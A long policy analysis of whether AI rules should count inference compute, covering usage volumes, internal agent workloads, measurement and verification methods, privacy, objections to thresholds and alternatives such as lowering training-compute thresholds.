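These are totals for the whole company, so a rule for individual models would need each model's traffic, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP a month still looks low for a large provider. Google's figure for 2024 was 9.7 trillion tokens a month. At that rate, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have taken five months to reach 10^25 FLOP. Google's volume grew about 330-fold in two years. At the latest growth rate, nearly sevenfold in a year, growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 15 months.

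Much of this growth probably comes from heavier use per person. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the number of people using Google's Gemini app each month rose from 400 million to over 900 million, while daily requests rose more than sevenfold. The average user was therefore sending about three times as many requests. Pichai also said that top companies were each processing about a trillion tokens a day. At that rate, a company using a model with 100 billion active parameters would use 10^25 FLOP in 50 days, perhaps with only a few thousand employees involved.

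API traffic has kept growing since then. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported in October that API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40% in three months. That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month from the API alone.

### Use inside the developer

A company can run a model on a huge scale before anyone outside has access to it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Such a model has almost no reach by the measure in Röttger and colleagues' study. Röttger and colleagues would count employees who use a private interface, but these are far fewer than the millions of users they suggest as a trigger.

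If those 30,000 agents ran day and night, they would work about as many hours as 126,000 people working 40 hours a week. This comparison only roughly indicates scale, because an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's. If each agent processed 50 tokens a second on a model with 100 billion active parameters, together they would use 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day and take almost 13 months to reach 10^25. A busy chatbot reaches that total in two weeks, so a threshold set there could miss an agent workforce of this size.

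Real agents may use much more, because they also process files and earlier messages. Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day by May 2026, according to Pichai. With a 100-billion-parameter model, this would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 FLOP in 17 days. Pichai said this use created a "powerful feedback loop" that helped Google improve Gemini 3.5, the model its staff were using. Internal use can therefore affect future models even without customers.

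Existing rules cover some of this use but don't measure it. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the AI Act applies to AI systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions, but says nobody has worked out what the Act's duties mean for inference. California's SB 53 covers extensive internal use but doesn't define how much use is extensive.

A compute threshold could supply the missing definition, but it would have to be far below 10^25. If it were 10^23 FLOP a month, a developer would cross it with about 3,900 agents of the kind in the example. The number would still be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could use twice as many agents without crossing the threshold by giving them a model half the size. Internal compute also includes safety tests. Ten rounds of the hacking tests described earlier, at 10^22 FLOP each, would reach 10^23, so the rule should exempt evaluations,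 as the Commission does when it counts training compute.

The reporting system proposed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* would not work well for internal use. Cloud companies would report a model's use only once it had consumed at least as much compute as training did, and the 30,000 agents in the example would take more than ten years to reach that level for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, also has no outside cloud company to report it.

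A more promising idea is the recommendation from Governor Newsom's panel that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Disclosure needs no threshold, so a moderate error in the figure wouldn't change anyone's legal status. It would also give the state information it can't get by counting customers or buying the product. The main weakness is that the amount of compute doesn't show what the agents were doing. A trillion tokens could come from suggestions that engineers accepted line by line, or from experiments that agents designed and ran themselves. Developers would have to report those uses separately for the total to be of much use in judging risk.

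Such reports would also have to be frequent. Google's internal volume was half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and had grown sixfold by May. The three-month interval that SB 53 normally sets for risk summaries would be too long for a figure that changes this fast. Monthly reports would add little work for a company that already tracks its token use daily.

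## Can inference compute be measured and verified?

A company that runs its own model can count the tokens it processes and convert them into FLOP, perhaps to within a factor of two. A regulator can roughly check the company's total against the number of chips it uses, but can hardly confirm the count for a single request. If someone runs an open model on their own machines, nobody else has a count.

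### How developers count training

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives providers two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware. The architecture method is the 6 × P × D formula. The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations can't start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for training language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take about 71 days to perform 4 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates but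 guessed 20% utilisation would calculate only half the true number of operations.

Providers have to document their method and keep the error within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. With that margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, though the gap varied a lot. Two estimates that far apart can both be within 30% of the truth, for example if one is 17% too high and the other 17% too low. If they differ by a factor of two, which the paper gives as the usual maximum, at least one must be off by more than 30%.

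One proposal is that regulators treat a more than tenfold gap between two estimates of a provider's inference compute as evidence that the provider isn't complying. But the provider supplies the data for both estimates, so agreement between them doesn't rule out fraud.

### What carries over to inference

The hardware formula works for a month of inference much as it does for a training run. It covers all the computation the chips did, whatever technique the host used. However, it can't isolate the compute used for one request, because the same chips usually work on many requests at once.

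For inference, the architecture formula becomes 2 × P × tokens, which a host can apply to a single request. A threshold on compute per task therefore depends on counting tokens, while a threshold on total serving volume could use either method.

Utilisation is less predictable for inference than for training. A training run keeps its chips busy for weeks, whereas a chatbot may get few requests at night. A host that measured utilisation on a busy afternoon and applied that figure to the whole month would overstate its total compute.

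### What the simple estimate misses

The 2P formula leaves out attention. For each new token, attention takes about four operations per earlier token for every unit of width in each layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 8.3 million operations for each earlier token. This adds 1% to the 2P estimate for the next token after 1,000 tokens and doubles it after 98,000.

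Reusing stored results can cause a much larger error in the other direction. An agent normally sends its whole history to the model with every call. If the host has kept the intermediate results from earlier calls in a key-value cache, it only has to process the new part. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and adds 1,000 tokens each time. It sends about 5 million tokens in total, but with a perfect cache the host processes only 100,000 of them. Counting every token sent would overstate the work about fifty-fold.

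Ansari found that the large providers already account for cached tokens separately. But caches expire. OpenAI's standard cache lasts five to ten minutes without use, and an hour at most. The same call can therefore take far more computation if the user makes it after the cache has expired.

Batching, in which a host processes several requests together, affects the hardware estimate but not the number of operations. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. A chip serving 40 requests together can fetch them once for all 40. Each request still needs its own operations, but its share of the chip's time is much smaller.

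Some hosts speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens. The large model checks the drafts in one pass and discards any that fail. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens, and the large one accepts two and adds one of its own. The user gets three tokens, but the large model processes five positions, so applying the 2P formula to the output understates the large model's compute by 40%. Ansari considered including in his survey a mechanism to account for draft models, but left it out because he found at most one academic source and no commercial product.

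The hardware method's estimate depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a regulator who assumes the wrong format will be off by about a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommend counting each operation once, whatever its format. When jobs with different formats share a chip, they would use the peak speed of the smallest format, although this may overstate the total.

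A model's host can easily count its hidden reasoning tokens, but it is hard for anyone else to check the count. OpenAI gives customers a summary of a model's reasoning rather than the full text, along with the number of reasoning tokens. A customer can recount the tokens in the visible answer but has to trust the provider about the rest. Providers often charge for reasoning tokens, which gives them a reason to keep accurate records but also to overstate the number.

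An agent may also call other models. If it processes a million tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model and another million with a 400-billion-parameter model, the second model accounts for 80% of the FLOP, which the total of 2 million tokens doesn't show. An agent might also use tools, for example by writing a short program that runs a physics simulation for ten hours. The formula would count the tokens in the program but none of the computation in the simulation. A law would have to specify whether that computation counts, since it isn't inference in the ordinary sense.

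Several of these errors are larger than the 30% the Commission allows for training. A regulator could still use the 2P formula as a convention, counting only newly processed tokens and adding attention compute for long contexts. Companies' estimates would be imprecise, but in the same way.

### One request, counted four ways

Suppose a programmer asks a question about a large file, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. She sends 20,000 tokens, 15,000 of which the host has already cached. The model writes 8,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 1,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes three minutes. The host runs the model on eight H100s, which handle 40 such requests at a time. It charges $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million cached tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These numbers are invented for illustration.

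| Measure | Result | Could a regulator audit it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 1,000 visible, 14,000 newly processed, 29,000 billed | Mostly, from usage records and bills, but the reasoning tokens need access to the host's logs |
| FLOP | 2.8 × 10^15, without attention | Only if the developer discloses the number of active parameters |
| Hardware time | 36 chip-seconds, one-fortieth of three minutes on eight chips | Not for one request, but roughly for all requests together |
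| Price | 15 cents | Easily, from the bill, but price is a poor measure of compute |

At peak speed, 36 chip-seconds would be enough for 3.6 × 10^16 operations, so the request used about 8% of the chips' capacity. A regulator who assumed 40% utilization, a normal figure for training, would overestimate the compute by a factor of five.

Price is also a misleading measure of compute. Output tokens account for 87% of the bill but only 64% of the operations, and the host could halve its prices without changing the amount of computation. Erben and colleagues, who considered cost as an alternative to compute for training thresholds, note that the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year.

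Tokens are the best unit for individual requests, and a regulator could use hardware time to check the total. This check can reveal a tenfold error but not one of 30%. At 8% utilisation, the eight chips would process about 270 million new tokens a day. If the host reported 27 million, the regulator would have good reason to ask why the chips were nearly idle. If the host reported 200 million, low demand overnight could explain the difference.

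### Who has the data

The information needed for a full count is often spread across several companies.

| Who | Tokens | Active parameters | Chip time | Which calls belong together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer serving its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only within its own products |
| Cloud company renting out chips | No | No | Yes | No |
| Company combining several providers' models | Yes, from usage records | Usually not | No | Yes |
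| User running an open model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody else does |

A developer that serves its own model has nearly all the relevant data, so it is the easiest to regulate but the hardest to check independently. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's training figures with data from its cloud company, but say this is less useful if the two are closely integrated or part of the same company. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, which would help here because the developer's employees may be the only people who know the real numbers.

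Cloud companies that rent out chips already have useful records of chip-hours, chip types, network layouts and power use, which they collect for business purposes, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But each company's records cover only its own customers, not chips that developers own. A cloud company that also sells access to models, as Amazon does through Bedrock, can count tokens too.

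The evidence for even a single request may be spread across borders. Ansari points out that a user in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which answers it in a data centre in a third. Providers' location records generally show where a request was routed, but they don't prove which chips processed it. Erben and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' cooperation to check many of the figures.

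When a company combines models from several providers, there may be no single party that can calculate the total compute. Suppose a legal research firm uses one provider's model to plan a search, a second to read the documents and a third to check the answer. Each provider sees only its own part. The firm knows that the calls belong together (though it's hard to define what counts as one task), but it can't convert the tokens into FLOP without knowing how large the models are. The developers could publish their FLOP per token, but that would tell competitors the approximate number of active parameters. They could instead give the figure to the regulator in confidence, and the firm could report its tokens for each model.

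For open models, the number of active parameters is usually public, and a user could easily count tokens. But when someone runs the model at home, there is no host to report the count. Ansari says there is "no shared monitoring substrate at all" in this case, and that regulators would have to rely on controls on the chips.

### Privacy

A record of every request is sensitive even if it leaves out the text. The times and token counts from a law firm's account could show when it started work on a large case and which nights its staff stayed late. If the record includes the prompts, it could also reveal clients' secrets.

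Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow monitoring detailed enough to enforce a rule. Measuring training compute is much less of a privacy problem, because a regulator who asks how long a company trained its model learns nothing about any particular user.

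Providers already keep some logs to detect abuse. OpenAI keeps them for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. OpenAI also offers arrangements under which it retains no customer data. Requiring providers to store every prompt for a year would conflict with such arrangements, so a rule about compute should require only counts.

Regulators could collect even less information under a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, which Ansari describes. Cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would work for a threshold on total compute. For a threshold on compute per task, someone would have to link the calls that make up each task, and the linked record would reveal more about what the customer was doing.

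Secure hardware might reduce this conflict. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that can produce a signed statement of which program it ran. An outsider could use the statement to confirm which model processed a request without reading the request. Ansari found that the components exist but that none of the providers he studied offers them through its interface for running models.

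### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

In September 2026, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system does (for example, by counting tokens), seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven restrict the system (for example, by limiting requests per minute).

He used a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and based the ratings on academic papers and providers' documentation from May 2026. He surveyed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and looked at Amazon in less depth. If he was unsure between two ratings, he chose the more cautious one.

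| Rating | Mechanisms | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | 15 | Counting tokens for each request |
| Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | 2 | Signed statements from secure hardware |
| Requires research, about 5 to 10 years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

"Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider uses the commercial components, not that a regulator could rely on them. Token counts, for instance, get the top rating even though they come from the provider's own records. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning so that its system can later recognise it as genuine, but the signature doesn't prove to an outsider how much computation the reasoning took. The mathematical proofs would provide stronger evidence, but producing one for a leading model takes too much computation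 to be practical.

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five mechanisms, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This weighting penalises small disagreements less than large ones, and the kappa without it is 0.53. With seven items, a single changed rating could move either number considerably, so the check gives only modest support for the ratings. It also can't show whether the providers' documentation was accurate, since the same page could have misled both raters.

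The ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari therefore also assessed each mechanism against four kinds of adversary, each at three levels of resources: developers, deployers (those who run the model), users, and people who retrain the model. He rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state.

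He rated none of the mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the model itself. He rated three partly effective and seventeen inadequate, mainly because a state can run models on its own computers, outside the commercial platforms where most of the mechanisms operate. Token accounting fails because the state would then be keeping its own records.

The three partly effective mechanisms are secure hardware, signed records of an agent's tool calls, and rate limits. Ansari includes rate limits because he thinks a state would still need commercial platforms to operate at commercial scale. That argument isn't convincing for a state with its own large data centres, so even the "partly effective" rating may be generous. The survey is more encouraging for ordinary domestic regulation, where most companies want to keep operating legally and the authorities can inspect their records.

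Counters built into the chips could eventually provide evidence that doesn't depend on the host's own records. According to Ansari's hardware paper, H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but these are meant for finding faults, not for resisting tampering. Secure versions could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. They would also count all the operations on a chip together, so a regulator would still need other records to divide the total among requests.

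### Telling training from inference

A regulator may also need to know what the chips were used for, because the current thresholds count training but not running models for customers. The hardware sometimes gives a good indication. Erben and colleagues say that a customer who uses tens of thousands of closely connected chips for a long time has probably carried out a large training run. Inference doesn't need such a concentrated cluster, since a host can spread requests across smaller sites.

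Software can also classify workloads from their use of power, memory and the network. Ansari's hardware paper cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the classifiers separated training from other computing in general, which is easier than separating it from inference on the same kind of model. Researchers also haven't systematically tested the classifiers against operators who try to deceive them.

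Even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose one in 100 jobs on a cloud service is a training run, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both training and other jobs. Among 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 other jobs. Only about one in six flagged jobs would be training, so a flag could justify asking the customer about the job but not penalizing them.

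Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers. The model writes practice attempts, which probably count towards training compute, but its chips may behave much as they do when it writes code for customers, which doesn't count. The purpose of the compute may also change later, if the developer decides to train on the model's answers to customers.

Measuring the chips cannot settle such cases, but good records might. A developer could label each job at the start as training, testing or serving customers, and record which outputs it later used to update a model. An auditor could then compare those labels with the data that went into training.

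## What are the arguments against regulating by inference compute?

The most serious objections to an inference threshold are that developers can't predict how much inference compute their models will use, and that high inference compute is a poor sign of danger. Customers decide how heavily they use a model, most heavy use is harmless, and a dangerous answer may take very little computation. These are good reasons not to attach burdensome duties to inference compute, but they are weaker objections to a rule that only requires companies to report it.

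### Customers control the total

A developer knows a model's training compute before release. Heim and Koessler point out that developers also have their own reasons to estimate it accurately in advance, because large training runs are so expensive. Developers can forecast inference compute too, but the actual amount depends on how other people use the model.

A developer may not be able to tell before release whether its model will cross an inference threshold. Suppose a company releases a model with 100 billion active parameters and expects customers to process 10 trillion tokens a month, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. One customer then builds a popular app on the model, and the volume rises to 100 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP a month, the developer now has new duties because of another company's success, when it's too late to test the model before release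 or train it more carefully. If other companies host the model, the developer may not know that it has crossed the threshold. This would fit badly with California's SB 53, which requires the state's review to consider whether people can tell in advance that the law will cover them.

A law can avoid most of these problems by using a number that the provider chooses. Under Caparelli Piochi's proposal, the provider declares the largest reasoning budget that customers can set, so it knows whether the model meets the threshold before anyone uses it. This relies on the provider controlling the hardware, so for open models Caparelli Piochi would accept disclosure in the model card instead.

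Foreseeability is therefore a strong objection to thresholds on total use but a weak one to limits on each task. Even for total use, it isn't always decisive. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms based on their number of users, which also depends on other people's choices. But those duties mostly concern how a platform runs its service, which it can change after it has grown.

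### A dangerous answer can be cheap

A regulator who treats high inference compute as a sign of danger will mostly flag harmless work. A model that already knows how to make a poison can explain the method in a thousand tokens, while an agent that spends four days moving a company's files to a new database may use a hundred thousand times as many.

Users can also add dangerous knowledge to a model with little compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives two examples. One is retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, which can increase risks that depend on current knowledge, such as those in biology and hacking. The other is a long context window, which lets a user paste in whole books or sensitive biological data. Processing 200,000 tokens of such data would take the 100-billion-parameter model about 4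 × 10^16 FLOP, not counting attention. A regulator worried about hacking might set a per-task threshold of 10^19 FLOP, which is 250 times as much.

Checking heavy users individually would also be difficult. Some proposals would have cloud companies verify the identity of customers who train large models, much as banks do with new clients. Ansari notes that these customers are few, easy to identify and run long jobs, whereas inference consists of a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by software.

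These arguments defeat a rule that treats high compute as grounds for suspicion. They are weaker against a rule that makes a company test its product before raising the compute limit on each task, because such a rule doesn't require guessing which customers are dangerous. The test would show whether working longer gives the model abilities that it lacks in short answers. Dangerous answers that take little compute would still need other safeguards, such as tests at the ordinary limit. Heim and Koessler make a similar concession about training thresholds, saying that rules on risks such as biased hiring decisions usually shouldn't depend on compute because those risks come largely from how people apply a model.

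### The model may already have duties

Many of the most heavily used models have probably already passed a training threshold. In the EU, providers of such models must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, including risks from longer reasoning. For these models, an inference threshold would give companies another number to calculate and dispute, and the regulator would learn only that a model it already supervises is popular or works for a long time.

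Regulators may also have enough models to supervise without counting inference compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26, with the number growing faster each year. It warns that this growth could strain governments' capacity to enforce the rules.

The objection assumes that training thresholds catch the models that matter. That assumption seemed fairly safe in 2024, partly because some improvements after pre-training work better on larger models, as Heim and Koessler noted. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 have since made it doubtful.

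The argument that a second threshold would be redundant is stronger in Europe, where the Commission can designate a model like R1 individually, than in the American states, which have no such power.

Even for models already subject to regulatory duties, the regulator should know when a company raises an agent's inference compute limit above the budget it tested. The company can report this without a new legal category.

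### How companies might stay below the line

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, make this argument about training in *Beyond FLOPs*. They say a threshold could steer developers away from designs that need a lot of compute, even if nobody had decided that this was good policy. They also suggest that developers might stop training at the threshold and release models that are more biased and error-prone than they would otherwise have been. They give no example of a company that has done this.

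An inference threshold could have a similar effect on reasoning. A company might end each job at 49 million tokens to stay under a 50 million threshold, even if the model needed another two million to check its work.

Safety checks are a harder problem because they often run models too. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model uses 50 million tokens on a job, which takes 10^19 FLOP. A 10-billion-parameter model that checks all its output for signs of an attack adds 10^18 FLOP. If the law counted both, a company that wanted to stay at 10^19 would have to shorten the job by about 9% or remove the monitor. Hooker finds a related flaw in training thresholds, which treat two models with the same compute alike even if only one has had safety training.

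The law could exempt monitoring, as the Commission exempts purely diagnostic tests from the training count. But some checks also make a model more capable. A reviewer that finds mistakes in a program and sends it back for correction makes the program safer and also helps the agent complete tasks it would otherwise have failed. A workable rule would exempt a monitor that can only block or flag an output, and count a reviewer whose comments the agent uses.

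Thresholds on total use could tempt a company to move its customers to a smaller, worse model, or to split its service between several models, to keep each model's total down. They could also disadvantage speakers of some languages. Hooker points out that training thresholds may penalise multilingual models, which tend to need more compute for each language they cover. Inference can require extra compute in every conversation, because many models split text in less common languages into more tokens.

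These incentives grow with the burden of crossing the threshold. Few companies would weaken a profitable agent to avoid one round of tests costing $10,000. They might if crossing the threshold made them liable for any harm or required a licence.

### Will high prices do the job instead?

Pistillo and Villalobos thought the loophole in training thresholds might stay small because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but pays for long reasoning every time. Ord likewise expects rapid growth in inference compute at deployment to reduce the impact of the first human-level models. If an ability costs $1,000 per use and chips are scarce, it can't spread very far, regardless of the law.

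Prices are falling, however, for two reasons. The first is that chips are getting cheaper to use. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which alone would cut the cost of a $1,000 job to $500 in about two years. The second is better models and software, which cut costs much faster. Even at the lowest of Ruiloba Portilla's estimates, a 27-fold fall each year, the same job would cost $37 within a year. Costs may fall more slowly for the hardest work, since those estimates come from standard tests.

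Cheaper chips don't change how many operations a job takes, so the job still crosses a threshold measured in FLOP. But when a better model needs fewer operations, the job can drop below the threshold just as more people become able to afford it.

High prices also do not deter someone with money and only one target. The UK's AI Security Institute paid roughly $10 for a long hacking attempt. At that price, a criminal group with $1 million could make 100,000 attempts, and might need only one to succeed. Large companies already spend on this scale routinely. Google's top customers each process a trillion tokens a day, which would cost around $200,000 at the same price per token.

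Cost slows the spread of a new ability, which gives regulators time to act. If an agent can break into a system for $1,000 today, many more people may be able to afford the same attack in a year or two. The price is therefore a good reason to test models at expensive settings early rather than leave the matter to the market.

### Hooker's case against compute

In her essay, Hooker doubts that any kind of compute, not just inference compute, is a good guide to risk. When she wrote it, she led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere.

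Her first argument is that the return on compute keeps changing. Better data, new model designs and improved training methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. On a public leaderboard for open models, the average of the best daily scores for models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She cites, for example, Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which outperforms the older BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters.

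She also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Researchers can forecast how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows, but often not how well the model will do a particular job. Programming ability has grown fairly predictably, while other abilities have changed much more erratically. Legislators therefore had no scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and she says that none of the policies explained the choice. As evidence that a threshold can fail to track danger, she cites the lower one for biological models in President Biden's executive order. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used about six times that amount of compute without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models.

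Part of her evidence is weaker than it looks. Several of her comparisons use the number of parameters, which isn't the same as compute. By the standard formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Many of the comparisons are also between models of different ages, so they show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that compute is useless for comparing models built at the same time.

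Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answers her on this point. It accepts that small models sometimes beat large ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently used the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. The article treats GPT-4 as a current model. Its claim has weakened since then, because GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model.

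Hooker lists inference among the things that training thresholds ignore, so supporters of an inference threshold sometimes cite her. But her main argument also counts against an inference threshold, because the benefit of extra inference varies widely between tasks too. Setting a separate threshold for each subject would bring back a problem she found in the executive order, where a developer could avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of its training data. For inference, someone would have to decide whether an agent searching a program for flaws is hacking or debugging.

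Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on the essay, adds that thresholds could divert safety staff and money from risks that already exist. This concern would also apply to an inference threshold, especially if the regulator had to check millions of usage records. The argument can be judged on its merits, although Cohere sells language models and would have to comply with such rules.

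Heim and Koessler cite Hooker and agree that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. They still want to use it as the first filter, whereas Hooker would keep it only as one measure among several. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also advises against using training compute alone, partly because it ignores how widely people adopt a model. Counting total inference compute would capture adoption to some extent, but it wouldn't distinguish many light users from a few heavy ones.

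### Is a compute threshold technologically neutral?

European law has a long-standing principle of technological neutrality, which holds that rules should avoid favouring one technical method over another. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the compute thresholds depart from this principle. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies supported the project, though the paper says they are not responsible for its contents.

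The AI Act originally defined AI systems by their purpose, and lawmakers added the compute thresholds after ChatGPT appeared. Meyers and colleagues think the thresholds lead companies and officials to focus on whether a model has reached a number, and perhaps on how to avoid reaching it, instead of on whether the model is risky. They also worry about small models derived from large ones. A small model probably inherits some of the large one's risks, but it can fall below the threshold if another company makes it.

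Counting inference compute as well as training compute would remove one bias but introduce another. A rule that counts only training favours companies that get their results from long reasoning, while one that also counts inference can favour more efficient agents. If two agents can break into the same systems, and one needs 10^20 FLOP while the other needs 10^18, a threshold of 10^19 would cover only the less efficient agent, whereas a neutral rule would treat them alike.

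Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a simple alternative. They say it is neutral between technologies, easier to measure and much harder to game, and that risk is proportionate to the number of people exposed. The claim about risk is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It is much less convincing for hacking, because a single customer may run thousands of agents, and a count of users could miss that risk.

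Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize FLOP thresholds but still want a clear line, because they think a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. Meyers and colleagues expect the EU's threshold to become less important as the AI Office gains experience. They think the number of providers will stay small enough for officials to examine the models more closely, whereas simple thresholds remain useful for company mergers because there are so many of them.

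### Costly duties and reporting duties

The strength of these objections depends on what happens when a company crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the most serious decisions and concludes that compute should never determine whether a company may proceed with a risky activity.

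*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates rules that restrict what companies may do from rules about process, such as a duty to register a large model with the government. Restrictions need careful weighing of costs and benefits. Registration often has little downside, and the government learns much more about which models exist. The paper is about thresholds on development, but the distinction also holds for inference if companies report totals and limits rather than individual requests. Reporting individual requests would raise privacy problems.

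| Objection | Against costly duties | Against reporting | Does it apply to training thresholds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers control the total | Strong for total use, weak for a limit the company sets | Weak | Hardly |
| Heavy use is harmless and danger can be cheap | Strong for restrictions on users, weaker for product tests | Weak for totals, strong for reports on each task | Partly |
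| The model already has duties | Fairly strong in the EU, weaker in the US states | Weak | No |
| Companies will distort their products | Strong if the duties are expensive | Weak | Yes |
| High prices limit use | Weak | Weak | No |
| Compute is a poor guide to risk | Strong if compute alone decides | Moderate, because the figures need interpretation | Yes |
| Compute isn't technologically neutral | Strong if compute alone decides | Weak | Yes |

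Someone who supports the current training thresholds can't consistently reject an inference threshold just because compute is a crude or non-neutral measure. A better reason to treat the two differently is that inference compute is harder to foresee, since a developer chooses how much compute to use in training but can't choose how many people will use the model.

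## What could regulators use instead of counting inference compute?

Regulators could respond to long reasoning by lowering the training threshold, testing models with large inference budgets, basing duties on test results, or regulating companies according to what they spend. The two testing options still require counting tokens, but only during the test, when the tester controls the number. All four options work poorly when a small firm runs a powerful open model.

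### Lowering the training threshold

Lawmakers could assume that long reasoning may later improve any model trained with a fairly large amount of compute, and lower the training-compute thresholds to cover such models from the start. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A tenfold cut would put the EU threshold at 10^24 FLOP, low enough to cover DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and the American one at 10^25, low enough to cover GPT-5. In 2024, Heim and Koessler called covering models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP "a very cautious approach". Lowering the thresholds gives a large margin of safety but is the option most likely to burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

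The cost is the number of extra models, for which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives past counts and median forecasts.

| Models released by | Over 10^23 FLOP | Over 10^24 | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 (observed) | 54 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | No forecast | No forecast | 77 | 24 |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | No forecast | No forecast | 165 | 81 |

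An American legislature that cut its threshold to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models above it at the end of 2026. By 2028 the same cut would only double the number, because more models would exceed both thresholds. No forecast covers 10^24, but in 2023 each tenfold cut below 10^25 multiplied the count by about three to five. If that ratio still holds, between 200 and 400 models will exceed 10^24 at the end of 2026. The EU would supervise fewer, since companies don't offer all of these models there.

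Counts at low thresholds also miss many models, because the forecasts use a database of only "notable" models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, but only 156 of them were notable. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together add only one to the total.

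Regulators could keep the number of covered models steady by setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run and updating it each quarter. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, which would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. That would cover GPT-5 but not R1, which used less than a tenth of that compute in training. GPT-5 would drop out once someone trained a model with over 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This approach would identify the leading models, but it couldn't track a fixed level of danger because coverage would depend on the size of the largest run.

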